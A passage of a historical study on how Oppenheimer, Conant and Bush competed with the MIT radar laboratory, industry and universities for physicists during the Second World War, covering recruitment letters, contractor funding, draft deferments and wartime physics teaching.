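The recruiters talked to McMillan before they talked to his employer. The process took less than eight weeks, but employers were likely to protest if they were told last. According to Seidel's *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*, Henry Smyth, who directed Princeton's uranium work, complained to Conant when Oppenheimer recruited his best physicists without telling him. Conant then told Oppenheimer that he would in future speak to department heads and laboratory directors himself before Oppenheimer approached their staff.

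Seidel connects the complaint with a Princeton group that lost its project early in 1943. But Smyth had already written about one of his men, Richard Feynman, on October 26, 1942. Conant's rule probably dates from about that time, because Oppenheimer was following it a week later.

### The request for Bacher, Herb and Kurie

On November 2 Oppenheimer asked Conant for Robert Bacher and Raymond Herb, both at the MIT Radiation Laboratory, and Franz Kurie, at San Diego. He thought it would be improper to approach either the men or their directors himself. He proposed that Conant obtain their releases before anyone discussed the work with the men. Lawrence and McMillan agreed.

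Bacher was Oppenheimer's first choice. He specialized in neutron physics and had worked for the Chicago project at Cornell as well as on radar at MIT, so he already knew much of the background. Oppenheimer thought him almost the only physicist in the country who could replace Fermi if Fermi had to stay in Chicago longer than expected. But he admitted that Bacher had a responsible job at MIT and that getting him released would not be easy.

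Herb's job at MIT carried somewhat less responsibility. At Wisconsin he had designed and operated two Van de Graaff accelerators, which use a very high static voltage to speed up particles. Oppenheimer planned to take both machines for the new laboratory, and he wanted Herb to supervise their removal, then install and run them. Kurie, who had been in charge of the cyclotron laboratory at Indiana, was to work with the Army's purchasing officer and organize the workshops.

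Oppenheimer explained to Conant, before being asked, why he could not use the physicists he already had. He said they were all busy with particular experiments. He also judged them harshly, though they would soon make up much of his staff. Their record on the project, he said, showed they were not suited to the new responsibilities.

Seidel quotes Conant's description of his three-step procedure. Conant first got clearance from "the top man in each organization who was likely to kick." Oppenheimer then approached the physicist and tried to persuade him. If the physicist hesitated, Conant, Groves, or both wrote to tell him how important it was to make this sacrifice for the war. Either the director or the physicist could therefore refuse, the director before the physicist had heard anything.

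This order was hard to keep to because so many physicists knew one another. McMillan had worked closely with Kurie at San Diego and had already sounded him out informally, so Oppenheimer told Conant in the same request that Kurie would presumably be glad to come.

### The list of November 9

A week later Oppenheimer (1942) sent Groves a personnel list so that the Army could start its security investigations. Of the 44 people on it, 22 experimenters and 7 theorists already worked for him. He wanted the other 15 released promptly, but had so far asked Conant for only some of them.

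He put a "1" beside 13 of the 29 men already working for him, meaning that he regarded them as essential. He used letters for the 15 outsiders. A "C" meant that he had asked Conant to obtain the man's release, and a "p" meant that the man was working on another part of the bomb project. In his covering letter he told Groves that only the first three outsiders listed, Kurie, Bacher and Herb, would be joining him, Manley and McMillan in the immediate future.

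Other letters showed who could vouch for each man. Lawrence, Oppenheimer or McMillan personally knew all fifteen outsiders except Feynman and Herrick Johnston, a chemist at Ohio State. The bomb project was looking for senior staff in much the same circle of acquaintances that Lawrence had used for radar two years earlier, so it was bound to find many of them at MIT.

| Physicist or chemist | Where he was in November 1942 | What he did next |
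|---|---|---|
| Robert Bacher | MIT Radiation Laboratory | Went to Los Alamos in 1943 to head experimental physics |
| Raymond Herb | MIT Radiation Laboratory | Stayed at MIT |
| James Lawson | MIT Radiation Laboratory | Stayed at MIT |
| Luis Alvarez | MIT Radiation Laboratory | Went to Los Alamos later in the war |
| Richard Feynman | Princeton | Went to Los Alamos in 1943 |
| Robert Wilson | Princeton | Went to Los Alamos in 1943 to lead the cyclotron group |
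| Lewis Delsasso | Princeton | Not among the recruits Seidel names |
| Enrico Fermi | Chicago | Advised Los Alamos in 1943 and moved there in 1944 |
| Herbert Anderson | Chicago | Went to Los Alamos in 1944 |
| Robert Christy | Chicago | Went to Los Alamos after Conant expedited his transfer |
| Franz Kurie | San Diego | Did not go to Los Alamos |
| William Fowler | Caltech | Stayed with the rocket project |
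| Percy Bridgman | Harvard | Stayed at Harvard |
| Donald Kerst | Illinois | Illinois released him in August 1943 |
| Herrick Johnston | Ohio State | Stayed at Ohio State |

At least eight of the fifteen eventually worked at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer did best with the six men at Princeton and Chicago, who were already working on uranium. At least five of them came. He got three of the other nine, and had to wait for all three. Seidel gives a similar result for the recruiting as a whole, in which Oppenheimer got 15 of the 33 physicists he sought.

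Oppenheimer wanted one more man from the radar laboratory than the four MIT men among the fifteen. He also marked Hans Bethe as essential, but listed him among the theorists "now working for us," even though he gave Bethe's current address as MIT. Bethe had spent the summer of 1942 with Oppenheimer's group in Berkeley, and Oppenheimer evidently still considered him part of it.

DuBridge had readily agreed to lend Bethe that summer. It was a small loss, because Bethe's contract was with Cornell and he was only visiting MIT. But in November Oppenheimer was asking for people who ran parts of the radar program.

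### Whether the radar laboratory could spare them

Conant's reply reached Oppenheimer late in November. He pointed out that the men would leave a gap in their laboratories, and he suggested a man named Eckhardt as a substitute for Kurie. Conant was trying to satisfy Oppenheimer without taking anyone from San Diego. Smith and Weiner think he probably meant E. A. Eckhardt, a physicist and vice president at Gulf's research company.

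Oppenheimer answered on November 30. He agreed that the men would leave a big hole, but he reminded Conant that people had made "dire predictions of disastrous disruption" when McMillan left MIT for San Diego. The radar laboratory had since flourished and expanded, and now had a very large number of first-rate men. He was therefore inclined not to take the expected refusals too seriously.

The example of McMillan is weaker than Oppenheimer made it sound. The laboratory grew because the armed services kept ordering radar sets, so its growth is poor evidence of how much it lost when McMillan left. He was also only one man, and he left in 1941, when a laboratory could still find replacements in physics departments. At the end of 1942 Oppenheimer wanted several physicists at once, and fewer people were left to replace them.

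He had a better argument available. The MIT laboratory could divide a missing man's duties among its other group leaders, while Los Alamos did not yet have anyone experienced to direct its experimental physics. Bacher could easily be more useful there, even if DuBridge was right that his departure would hurt the MIT laboratory. But somebody had to compare the two losses, and DuBridge could judge only the loss to his own laboratory, because he did not know what the bomb project needed.

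Oppenheimer's one concession was to let the men stay in their old jobs long enough to reduce the disruption. He also asked for a fundamental settlement of the personnel question, and said it could hardly be complete unless Bush took part. Bush headed OSRD and chaired the Military Policy Committee, so he could speak for both radar and the bomb. Oppenheimer added that he would be misleading Conant if he promised to do the job without substantially more people.

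Oppenheimer resisted substitutes for two reasons. Most of the work involved atomic physics, so a man from another field would be less useful. Kurie, for example, was to install and service the cyclotron. Oppenheimer also thought that a small, isolated group needed some warmth and trust, which he could be sure of only with men he already knew. The first reason applies to any specialized laboratory. The need for trust helps explain why the same few names kept coming up, and it would have ruled out nearly everyone the National Roster could suggest. Still, he was willing to talk to Eckhardt if nothing else worked.

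### Recruiting in Cambridge

In mid-December Oppenheimer went to Cambridge himself. He had a long talk with Hans Bethe and his wife, Rose, about pay and living conditions, since he was asking families to leave a comfortable city for a remote Army post. The Bethes sent him a list of questions on December 22, and he replied on the 28th with details that included the stoves and the laundry. He told them there would be a hospital, a school, and a café that could seat about twenty people. Rose Bethe had offered to run an employment agency until the laboratory could hire professional staff, and he accepted.

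He planned to pay professors twelve-tenths of their university salaries. University pay usually covered ten months, so a professor who had earned $4,000 would earn $4,800 for a full year. He would pay younger physicists on the same scale as MIT. A radar physicist would therefore earn little more by moving, and the two laboratories avoided bidding against each other for young staff.

Bethe had already started recruiting for Los Alamos inside the radar laboratory at MIT, where Isidor Rabi was associate director. Bethe reported that Norman Ramsey, who like Rabi was on leave from Columbia, would come if Rabi did. Rabi was wavering, but Bethe had not convinced him.

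In his letter of December 28, Oppenheimer told the Bethes that he could not give Ramsey's name to Conant at that time "because of my promise." He did not explain what he had promised, or to whom, in any of the letters that Smith and Weiner print from the following months. But in the December letter he also mentioned "the men promised us" and commitments that Conant and Bush had still to meet. Most likely, Conant and Bush had agreed to obtain certain men, and Oppenheimer had agreed in return not to ask for others for the time being. This explanation fits Ramsey's absence from the fifteen outsiders on the November list. It also fits a letter of February 1, in which Oppenheimer asked for two administrators and described his other personnel needs as modest.

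If there was such a bargain, DuBridge's laboratory could plan for losing a known number of people, and Oppenheimer would get senior men who could attract others. He told the Bethes that if the promised men came, many more would want to follow, which would make their releases much easier to obtain. He seems to have thought that a director would struggle to keep a physicist who wanted to leave.

Ramsey went to Los Alamos in 1943 although Rabi stayed behind, so neither his condition in December nor Oppenheimer's promise was final.

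### The physicists' conditions

In January 1943 Oppenheimer told Conant that of the men he had approached, only Bacher had agreed to come, and that agreement soon came into doubt. On January 30, Oppenheimer and McMillan met Bacher, Rabi and Alvarez at the Biltmore Hotel in New York. Bacher asked who would have final authority over the laboratory. He recalled that it took some time to get the answer out of Oppenheimer, and that the others were horrified to learn that the scientists would be Army officers.

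Groves wanted a military laboratory, and Oppenheimer had agreed to take a commission. OSTI's *Establishing Los Alamos* says Oppenheimer himself feared that a military chain of command would be bad for scientific decisions. But two days after the meeting, he told Conant that he had tried to persuade the others their fears were groundless, so he was probably less worried than they were.

With the other men's agreement, Rabi set four conditions for the project's success. The laboratory had to be civilian, because otherwise military superiors could overrule it on scientific questions and mixed staffs would quarrel. The Army could carry out security measures, but the laboratory had to choose them. It needed to buy equipment through an OSRD contract as well as through the Army. And it needed a high priority for a few essential people.

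Two of those people were administrators: Dana Mitchell, who handled purchasing for Columbia's physics department, and Alexander Allen of the MIT Radiation Laboratory. Oppenheimer suggested that he might need them for only six months. Mitchell went to Los Alamos and became head of procurement, but Allen did not go.

On February 1 Oppenheimer reported to Conant that Bush agreed with all four conditions. But Groves now had authority over the project, and Bush would not take these decisions away from him. Bush was also unwilling to ask for the release of any men until the decisions were made. Whether or not Bush intended it, his refusal gave Groves a strong reason to compromise, because Groves had a site and a construction crew but very few senior experimenters.

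Oppenheimer warned that if Groves did not meet the conditions, the MIT physicists would stay away, and many who had already planned to join would reconsider because of the "solidarity of physicists." Unlike a Navy project, the physicists could make their participation depend on how the Army ran the laboratory, because each of them was free to refuse.

Groves and Conant replied on February 25 in *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (1943). They promised that the laboratory would be civilian while it did experimental research. They planned to replace the civilians with commissioned officers for the later, dangerous work, but not before January 1, 1944, and nobody who joined as a civilian would have to accept a commission. The Army never made this change. They also promised practically the same policy on draft deferment as OSRD's, so a young man would not lose his deferment by moving from radar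 to the bomb.

They wrote the letter partly for recruiting, and told Oppenheimer he could show it to anyone he was trying to hire. Candidates could read that the President had given the project the highest priority, and that "through Dr. Conant complete access to the scientific world is guaranteed." Nothing in the letter obliges an employer to let anyone go. The phrase about access can sound like a right to take people from other laboratories, but it follows a sentence about consulting Conant on scientific problems and research programs.

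### Bacher and Bethe come, Rabi stays

The next day Oppenheimer wrote to Rabi that he had made a "strong and extremely painful attempt" to have the project transferred to OSRD, and had failed. Bush did not think OSRD's position was strong enough to take the responsibility. Oppenheimer did not ask Rabi to join, saying he knew Rabi had good personal reasons not to. He compared Rabi to a violinist of Toscanini's who did not like music.

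Rabi objected to the work itself as well as to the Army. He had called the project "the culmination of three centuries of physics", and Oppenheimer replied that he would take a different stand if he believed this too. Oppenheimer saw the project mainly as the wartime development of a weapon of some consequence, and he did not think the Nazis left any choice about developing it. The two men disagreed about whether a physicist should be doing this work, and neither Bush nor Conant could settle that by releasing physicists from radar work.

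Oppenheimer asked Rabi to attend an April conference on the laboratory's physics and to help recruit Bethe and Bacher, but he did not ask Rabi himself to join. Rabi was associate director of the radar laboratory, where Bethe and Bacher worked. Oppenheimer made the request openly, sending copies to Conant and Groves, who were supposed to approve such approaches.

Bethe came and headed theoretical physics. Bacher took longer to decide. He attended the April planning conference but had not committed himself when it ended. On April 28 Oppenheimer offered him the direction of all experimental physics, a seat on the governing board and a good deal of freedom to hire engineers. He told Bacher that his experience as an administrator, his background in neutron physics and his knowledge of the past year's work at MIT made him very nearly unique. By 1943 Bacher was more valuable to Los Alamos partly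 because of his job at the radar laboratory, which he would have to leave. It had probably added to his administrative experience and had certainly given him his knowledge of the MIT work.

Oppenheimer wanted an answer without further delay, but he accepted that Bacher could not leave MIT before the middle of June, the concession he had offered Conant in November. Bacher accepted in a letter that he said was also his resignation, effective on the day the Army took over. The earliest date he could leave MIT was more than seven months after the first request. Oppenheimer had hoped to have him for the planning, but got only part of his time for it.

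Rabi became a consultant, which kept him in charge of radar work and let Los Alamos use his judgment and connections. In his April offer, Oppenheimer also asked Bacher to work with Rabi on finding more staff, since much of the recruiting could not be done from New Mexico. Consulting was a sensible way to share a senior physicist who could contribute mainly through advice, but it would not have worked for Herb, who was supposed to take apart and rebuild accelerators.

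Herb never came to Los Alamos, but the laboratory took the two Wisconsin accelerators, and other physicists from Wisconsin and Minnesota who had worked on such machines were available to run them. The laboratory therefore needed Herb less urgently than Oppenheimer had believed in November.

It is less clear why Kurie did not join Los Alamos. In December Oppenheimer understood that he was "very anxious" to come, and planned to look into it once Conant and Bush had had a chance to keep their commitments. Seidel writes that Lawrence did not release Kurie, and describes him as a member of the Berkeley Radiation Laboratory. But on November 9 Oppenheimer listed him at Point Loma, in San Diego, and Lawrence had supported the request for him a week earlier. Lawrence may have changed his mind, or Kurie may have moved in the meantime to Berkeley, where Smith and Weiner also place him. Either way, an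 employer probably stopped Kurie, whereas Rabi made his own choice.

### How Bush and Conant settled the claims

Bush and Conant mostly bargained. Conant negotiated with the directors, offered a substitute for Kurie and wrote persuasive letters to individuals. Although he was convinced that the bomb project was important, he did not simply grant Oppenheimer's requests, and he did not order DuBridge to give anyone up, so far as the surviving letters show. His influence was limited even at Harvard, his own university, where Seidel writes that Oppenheimer could not get John Van Vleck released.

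In February 1943 Bush refused to request any releases, which was the closest he came to making a ruling. His refusal could hold up the whole process because Conant's rule required a request to the director before anyone approached the physicist. After Groves compromised, Bush had no further reason to refuse, but he still could not make a physicist accept.

For a time, employers could veto a physicist's move. Manley did not persuade the president of the University of Illinois to release Donald Kerst until August 1943, nine months after Kerst's name went on the list. Kerst was perfecting the betatron, an electron accelerator that Los Alamos wanted for taking X-ray pictures of explosions. Scientists could refuse a job, but they generally needed their employer's consent to change jobs in wartime, although Groves later said that they had complete freedom in their choice of jobs because they were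 civilians.

The result was tolerable for the radar laboratory. It lost Bacher and Bethe in 1943, with months of warning in both cases, and kept Herb, Lawson, Allen and Rabi. Los Alamos got the two people it wanted most because they eventually agreed to go, but the delay caused almost all of its problems there. A settlement in November might have brought Bacher to Los Alamos before the building plans were complete.

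### What the bomb's priority rating was worth

The bomb project had a claim to AAA priority, the highest rating for scarce supplies, which required suppliers to fill an order before any with a lower rating. In the Nuclear Museum's *James B. Conant's Interview* (1965), Conant said that the project had depended on getting top priority for both manpower and materials. He remembered having to take scientists from all kinds of other laboratories, and a good deal of grumbling from people who knew only vaguely what was going on. He said that Groves wanted men but did not know about the resistance, and that the people to ask about it were those "you had to rob".

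Conant told the interviewer that he remembered nothing about an important 1942 meeting, and that nobody could write reliable memoirs after 25 years. But he was sure about the struggle over priorities. He spoke mostly about construction, workers and materials, and did not say that any physicist had been transferred because of a priority rating.

The Manhattan District's own personnel history describes the hiring of scientists separately from hiring under the manpower priority system. Under that system, the United States Employment Service sent an applicant to a favored employer before offering him any other job. The District first used this informally to find laborers for its plants in Tennessee, and later had the top priority nationwide. It obtained scientists through contracts with universities and companies, or because their employers released them. The history leaves out Los Alamos, but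 Oppenheimer's letters describe scientists being obtained the same way there.

A priority for applicants was little use for hiring Bacher, who was not looking for work and had no dealings with the Employment Service. The President's support probably helped informally, since Conant could mention it to a reluctant director and Oppenheimer could show it to a recruit in writing. But the project already had that support in February 1943, when Bush declined to ask for releases, and it did not get Oppenheimer any recruits that month.

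No one forced DuBridge to release physicists, but the government used much stronger methods to get some skilled workers. The District borrowed electricians from their employers for ninety days at a time. When it could not find enough machinists and toolmakers, the War Manpower Commission forced other employers to release them, even when companies doing urgent war work protested.

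## Industrial laboratories as suppliers and competitors, 1940–1945

The war laboratories needed physicists from industry as well as from universities, but they also needed industry to make their weapons. Companies such as Bell Telephone Laboratories, General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA lent scientists to government projects, did research under contract to OSRD, and hired physicists for war production. A company could help a university laboratory with a radar set while competing with it for the same young physicists.

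According to Baxter, OSRD and its contractors competed for scientists mainly with the makers of explosives, synthetic rubber, high-octane gasoline and electronic equipment. The first three industries needed chemists more than physicists, so the electronics companies were the more serious rivals for physicists. Some of them had worked on radar before the NDRC existed. RCA built one of two experimental sets that the Navy put on battleships in 1938. It then won the Navy's first production order, for six sets, which went into service in 1940 on a battleship, an aircraft carrier and four cruisers.

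### Physicists on company payrolls

A postwar survey gives a rough idea of how many physicists worked in industry in 1940. Columbia University's engineering school sent a questionnaire to about 3,300 industrial laboratories, and 1,436 had returned usable answers by early 1952. The American Institute of Physics reported that these laboratories employed 44,639 professional research workers, including 1,988 physicists. That is an average of about 1.4 physicists per laboratory, so many laboratories probably had none.

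The Institute's register listed about 10,000 professional physicists in the 1950s, so the survey found about a fifth of them in industry. A fifth of the 4,600 physicists at work in 1941 would be about 900. The real share in 1952 was higher, because more than half of the laboratories did not answer, but industry's share had probably grown since 1940, along with the electronics business. About 1,000 industrial physicists in 1940 is a reasonable guess, though it could easily be wrong by several hundred.

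### OSRD's contracts with companies

OSRD contracted with more companies than universities but gave universities most of the money. A March 1944 Harvard Crimson article, *NDRC Led by Conant Formulates Research*, lists about 205 industrial organizations and 124 academic institutions. *Inventing the Endless Frontier* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) reports 2,254 contracts with 461 contractors over the whole war. The amounts in the table come from Gross and Sampat's later paper on the wartime model.

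| Contractor | OSRD contracts (millions of dollars) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Western Electric | 15.2 | 3.3% |
| General Electric | 7.6 | 1.6% |
| RCA | 6.0 | 1.3% |
| Eastman Kodak | 4.3 | 0.9% |
| Westinghouse | 3.9 | 0.8% |
| Ten largest company contractors | 57.8 | 12.5% |
| MIT | 106.8 | 23.1% |
| Ten largest university contractors | 284.0 | 61.5% |

MIT received almost twice as much as the ten largest companies together. The share for all companies is less certain. The percentages in the table imply a total of about $462 million, and the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) puts OSRD's spending on contracts with universities and other nonprofit institutions at more than $330 million. If the two figures are comparable, companies received at most about $130 million, and their share was between an eighth and three-tenths. Using OSRD's total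 spending of $536 million instead would raise the upper limit to 38 percent.

Companies made far more from manufacturing the weapons than from research contracts. According to The Harvard Crimson, the Army and Navy had bought or ordered about $2 billion worth of OSRD-developed equipment by March 1944. Baxter puts the figure for spring 1945 at more than $4 billion, about nine times the value of all the research contracts.

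### Research at cost

OSRD's contracts repaid a company's costs, including physicists' salaries and some overhead, but allowed no profit, on the theory that a firm should make its money from production. This gave companies a reason to keep their best physicists on company projects, where solving a problem in a product that the Navy was about to order could lead to a profit.

An OSRD contract could still pay off later if the company went on to manufacture the device, because the research taught it how to make something it might soon be selling. After Pearl Harbor, OSRD surveyed industrial facilities with later manufacture in mind. It wanted companies mainly for the late stages of development, between laboratory trials and large-scale production, and expected some of them to become the manufacturers.

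Patents caused more trouble than profits did. The NDRC's first standard contract let the committee decide who would own any inventions, and several companies refused to sign it. Gross and Sampat quote Irvin Stewart, OSRD's executive secretary, who explained that the NDRC was asking leading companies "to take their best men off their own problems" and work at cost. A company could then lose the right to use its own staff's inventions while the government licensed them to its competitors. Some of those inventions might have been small changes to things the company had developed with its own money.

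After long negotiations, the NDRC agreed that a company could patent its inventions and that the government would get a free license for defense purposes. The government kept stronger patent rights in its contracts with the big university laboratories, including MIT's. The compromise probably reduced the need to move scientists, because companies could now accept OSRD problems and work on them in their own laboratories.

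University pay scales gave companies an advantage in hiring. The MIT Radiation Laboratory paid recruits from industry more than professors on leave, so it could hire a company engineer without cutting his pay, but a university physicist might have earned more at a company. Professors still had good reasons to stay, since they had posts to return to and often had friends at the laboratory. New graduates had no posts waiting for them, and a company could outbid the pay scale that MIT and Los Alamos shared for younger physicists.

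### From a working model to a factory

A university laboratory could build a working radar set, but not thousands of them. Bush told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that a new device had to go through research, engineering development, a small production run for field tests, and then engineering for quantity production. Skipping any stage would make the device ineffective.

Bush set up an office, at first called the "few-quick" organization, to find companies that could make the first units fast. A field test might need only one radar set, but thousands of rockets or incendiary bombs. The office preferred manufacturers that could later produce the equipment on a large scale. It also had to make sure the equipment was rugged enough for combat. Baxter writes that many scientists writhed as they watched testers handle their delicate devices roughly.

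General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and Western Electric manufactured radar in quantity. General Electric also did a good deal of the research. It received 3.2 percent of OSRD's radar money, or about $5 million, roughly two-thirds of its total OSRD funding.

The university laboratories therefore had a reason not to recruit too heavily from these companies. If DuBridge hired away the engineers who were preparing an MIT radar set for production, the set would reach the Navy later. But when he lost a physicist to Los Alamos, his own program got nothing in return.

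### Bell Telephone Laboratories

Bell was the research organization of the national telephone system, and its associate company Western Electric made the system's equipment. Bell had unusually good connections to the NDRC through Jewett and its own member on the Microwave Committee.

In October 1940 the head of Bell proposed putting the new radar laboratory in Bell's buildings. According to Wikipedia, he said Bell had managed similar research during the First World War. Bush, Alfred Loomis and Edward Bowles argued for putting it at a university. Bell had more experience, but professors would have had to join a company to work there. RCA, Westinghouse and General Electric would also have had to share their work with a laboratory inside a competitor.

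Bell continued its own radar work. Charles Townes, a young physicist who later invented the maser, the forerunner of the laser, designed radar bombing systems there during the war, according to Invention & Technology's *Bell Laboratories*. Other staff did secret work outside radar, including Claude Shannon, who worked on cryptography and later said that he had been thinking about information theory the whole time.

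The clearest example of a scientist lent by Bell is C. N. Hickman, who ran the NDRC's rocket group at Indian Head. *Multiple Tube Rocket Launchers* (Siegmund, 1946), an article in Bell's own magazine, traces Hickman's interest in rockets to the First World War, when he worked closely with the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard. In June 1940 Hickman wrote memoranda proposing rockets for aircraft, tanks, ships and infantry, and the ideas went to Jewett. Bell could probably spare him much more easily than an expert on microwave tubes, since a telephone company had little use for a rocket expert.

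Bell may also have supplied people to the bomb project. WestView News' *Bell Labs* (2013) describes a group there that solved a diffusion problem for the bomb, after which everyone in it soon left "for parts unknown." This is an anecdote printed in a local newspaper almost seventy years later, and it does not establish where they went. If the account is accurate, Bell gave up a whole group that had finished its task, which would have disrupted its other work less than losing people in the middle of a project.

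It is not clear whether Bell ever refused to lend a scientist. It may seldom have needed to, because the NDRC's organizers had decided at the start to take few people from industry. Bell could also offer to do the work itself, as when it helped with the photoelectric fuze without handing its engineers over to the Bureau of Standards. A small physics department that wanted to keep its only expert on a subject could rarely make that offer.

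### Moving between companies and universities

Townes spent the war at a company and then accepted a position at Columbia. John Bardeen, a theoretical physicist at the University of Minnesota, moved from academia to industry by way of a federal laboratory. In the spring of 1941 he joined the Naval Ordnance Laboratory, which was working on ways to protect ships from magnetic mines and on more than a hundred related projects. According to *True Genius* (Hoddeson, 2002), the laboratory recruited aggressively against stiff competition. Minnesota's physics chairman, Jay Buchta, was at first reluctant to release Bardeen, but the university agreed to let him go for the war. Afterward Bardeen went to Bell instead of returning to Minnesota, and there he helped invent the transistor.

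Both men's careers show that a physicist's wartime job did not determine where he worked afterwards. When the war ended, a company could hire people it could not easily have taken from a war project. Neither career shows a physicist choosing between wartime offers from MIT and Bell.

Some physicists had little chance of working for a company. Sidney Millman, who had worked on radar at Columbia, was only the second Jewish scientist hired by Bell, according to an exhibit at the Morven museum. The MIT Radiation Laboratory had made Isidor Rabi, who was also Jewish, its associate director. If other companies hired as Bell did, prejudice kept them from competing for some of the country's best physicists and helped the university laboratories.

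### Young engineers and the draft

Companies depended on young engineers as much as the MIT Radiation Laboratory did. Baxter cites a General Electric official who testified that 30 percent of the graduate electrical engineers at the important companies in his field were between 22 and 25. At the MIT laboratory in March 1944, 240 of the 925 men with staff ratings, or 26 percent, were in that age group.

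The official's company stood to lose these men, so he had a reason to make their loss sound serious. But his figure is close to MIT's, which makes it believable. The figure mattered in 1944 because the President had just ordered draft boards to review the deferments of all men under 26.

A company had a better chance of keeping a young scientist if a government agency would support his deferment. Some large drug companies were paying for their own war research on malaria and filariasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. Because this work was not under government contract, no agency could put in a claim for their chemists. Bush took up the chemists' case with the Army, and with General Styer's help he got deferments for a considerable number of them.

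The same difficulty could have affected a physicist at an electrical company. A firm that paid for its own war research kept full control of its inventions and could choose its own problems. But it gave up the protection that came with a government contract, and might lose the people doing the work.

### Bush and General Henry in 1945

In January 1945 the draft authorities ordered a review of deferments for men aged 26 to 29. OSRD was one of three agencies allowed to keep all their people in this group. Industry expected to lose 70 percent of its scientists of that age, so a young engineer was now much safer from the draft at MIT than at a factory making MIT's radar sets.

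These men were harder to replace than the 23-year-olds at risk the year before. An engineer of 28 might have had six years of experience, and a physicist that age might have finished his doctorate and begun to lead research. Bush thought the cut would leave industry with dangerously few scientists and engineers. He doubted that companies could then produce OSRD's equipment in time.

General S. G. Henry, the Army's new Assistant Chief of Staff for Personnel, made a strong case for taking engineers. As the Army advanced through France, Belgium and Germany, it often could not replace its casualties, and some divisions stayed at the front for months at a time. Infantrymen in those divisions had a good claim to relief, even if their replacements were engineers.

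Bush had the stronger case on physicists, because drafting them would have given the Army few men. If industry had 2,000 physicists by 1945, twice the estimate for 1940, and a fifth of them were aged 26 to 29, taking 70 percent of that age group would have yielded 280 men, fewer than two rifle companies. Henry's case is stronger for engineers. The National Roster had counted 57,800 electrical engineers in 1941. If half of them worked in industry and a fifth of those were in the age group, taking the same percentage would have yielded about 4,000 men, more than an infantry regiment. But exempting only the physicists would not have met Bush's objection, because the factories depended mainly on engineers.

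Bush wrote to Henry in August 1945, after the war had ended, that military needs alone had in effect determined how many men the draft took. Germany had surrendered less than four months after the January order, and Japan in August, so the loss of these engineers had little time to delay weapons that the Army and Navy could still have used.

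## University departments and the demand for physics teaching, 1941–1945

In May 1940 Oppenheimer wrote to Wheeler Loomis, who still ran the physics department at Illinois, to recommend Sidney Dancoff for a one-year instructorship. Dancoff had published good research and taught well, but he had no permanent post. Oppenheimer explained that there were few jobs for theorists and that Dancoff had been competing with older men.

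A year later, physicists were in short supply. In a letter dated May 17, 1941, which Smith and Weiner also print, Oppenheimer warned friends in Seattle that their university would struggle to hire any decent physicist, "with the demand suddenly exceeding the supply so violently."

After supplying physicists to the war laboratories, university departments had to rely on the people who remained to teach soldiers, sailors and factory staff as well as their own students.

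### How the departments emptied

Oppenheimer, who taught at both Berkeley and Caltech, told friends that war work had taken almost everyone active in physics at Caltech. Those who remained were swamped with teaching, administration and defense problems of their own. Berkeley had lost Alvarez, McMillan, Robert Brode, Leonard Loeb and, by Oppenheimer's estimate, two-thirds of Lawrence's time.

The number of graduate students was also "way down." The losses were heaviest among students about to finish, especially in nuclear physics. Oppenheimer expected physics "in our sense" to just about stop by the following year. The United States was still at peace, and Caltech's own rocket project had not yet begun.

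Harvard's physics department lost a third of its permanent staff between October 1941 and March 1942, The Harvard Crimson's *Largest War Changes in Physical Sciences* reported. Several of the remaining staff were combining teaching with defense research. The mathematics department had lost one instructor, to the draft, over a slightly longer period. The war laboratories had much less use for mathematicians than for physicists.

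At Illinois about two-thirds of the regular physics faculty, including Loomis, eventually left for war research. Maurice Goldhaber, a nuclear physicist, stayed because the war projects would not accept him or his wife, the physicist Gertrude Scharff-Goldhaber, due to their foreign origin. This rule was applied inconsistently, since Fermi and Bethe were also born abroad. Because Goldhaber stayed, Illinois had someone who could supervise research students, and he directed much of the basic research the department completed during the war.

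In September 1945 the Princeton Alumni Weekly reported that all of Princeton's 1941 physics staff had done war research at some point, three-quarters of them on the atomic bomb. Some of them did this work without leaving Princeton. Robert Wilson's group worked there on separating uranium until it left for Los Alamos in early 1943, and Henry Smyth went on running the department while he was also associate director of the Metallurgical Laboratory. But professors who spent their days on war research at Princeton still had little time for students.

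### Why so many people had to learn physics

David Kaiser, a historian of physics at MIT, writes in Literary Hub's *Why Was WWII Called the 'Physicists' War'?* that the phrase "the physicists' war" came into use before Pearl Harbor and referred to teaching. It now suggests radar and the bomb, but both were secret when the public first heard it. The Army was growing fast, and many recruits did not know how to measure an angle, use a simple radio or work out where a distant sound came from. High school and college physics courses taught these skills. According to Kaiser, physics departments were advised to stop teaching nuclear physics during the war and put more enlisted men through elementary courses.

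The federal government also paid colleges to train civilians for defense work. The program began in 1940–41 with short engineering courses and added physics, chemistry and production supervision the next year. About 450,000 people enrolled at 196 institutions in that second year, according to the U.S. Office of Education's wartime bulletin *Engineering, Science, and Management War Training*. The year's courses cost about $20 million, or $44 a person, and Congress provided $30 million for the following year.

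Each college asked nearby industries what they needed before it proposed a course. Courses lasted from a few weeks to several months, and many met after working hours. Most of the trainees probably studied engineering or production, but the subjects also included geometrical optics and the use of X-rays to analyze metals. The government did not allow correspondence courses, so every class needed a qualified teacher. Regular college students could enroll only if they were about to enter war work or the armed forces, so nearly all the trainees were in addition to the colleges' regular students.

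The two largest military programs, the Army Specialized Training Program and the Navy's V-12 program, began in 1943. The Army sent enlisted men to college as privates and set their curriculum. *Colleges Will Help Army Training Program*, in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, printed a directive that gave academic work priority over military training. The Navy sent future officers to college.

| Program | Students | Enrollment | Physics |
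|---|---|---|---|
| Federal war-training courses | Mainly civilians in war jobs or preparing for them | About 450,000 in 1941–42 | One of several subjects a college could offer |
| Army Specialized Training Program | Enlisted soldiers | More than 200,000 over the whole program | Part of the basic engineering course |
| Navy V-12 | Future officers | About 125,000 over the whole program | Part of the first year for most students |

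If 60,000 soldiers and sailors were studying physics at once, in classes of thirty, and each teacher took four classes, colleges would have needed 500 full-time physics teachers for these students alone. That is more than a tenth of the 4,600 physicists at work in 1941, many of whom had already left for war laboratories. This estimate is rough, and the true number could easily have been half or twice as large.

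The services also needed radar specialists. In October 1941 the Office of Scientific Personnel wrote to universities about an "impending and urgent need" for people trained in ultra-high-frequency radio. The Harvard Crimson (1941) printed the letter and reported that Harvard was starting a course at once. Later in the war, 4,230 officers took courses at Harvard's Graduate School of Engineering in one academic year, and radar was the basis of the training for most of them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Officers' Training Has Stressed Radar Work*. Professors who understood microwaves could teach officers to use radar at Harvard or help design it at MIT, two miles away.

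### How colleges coped

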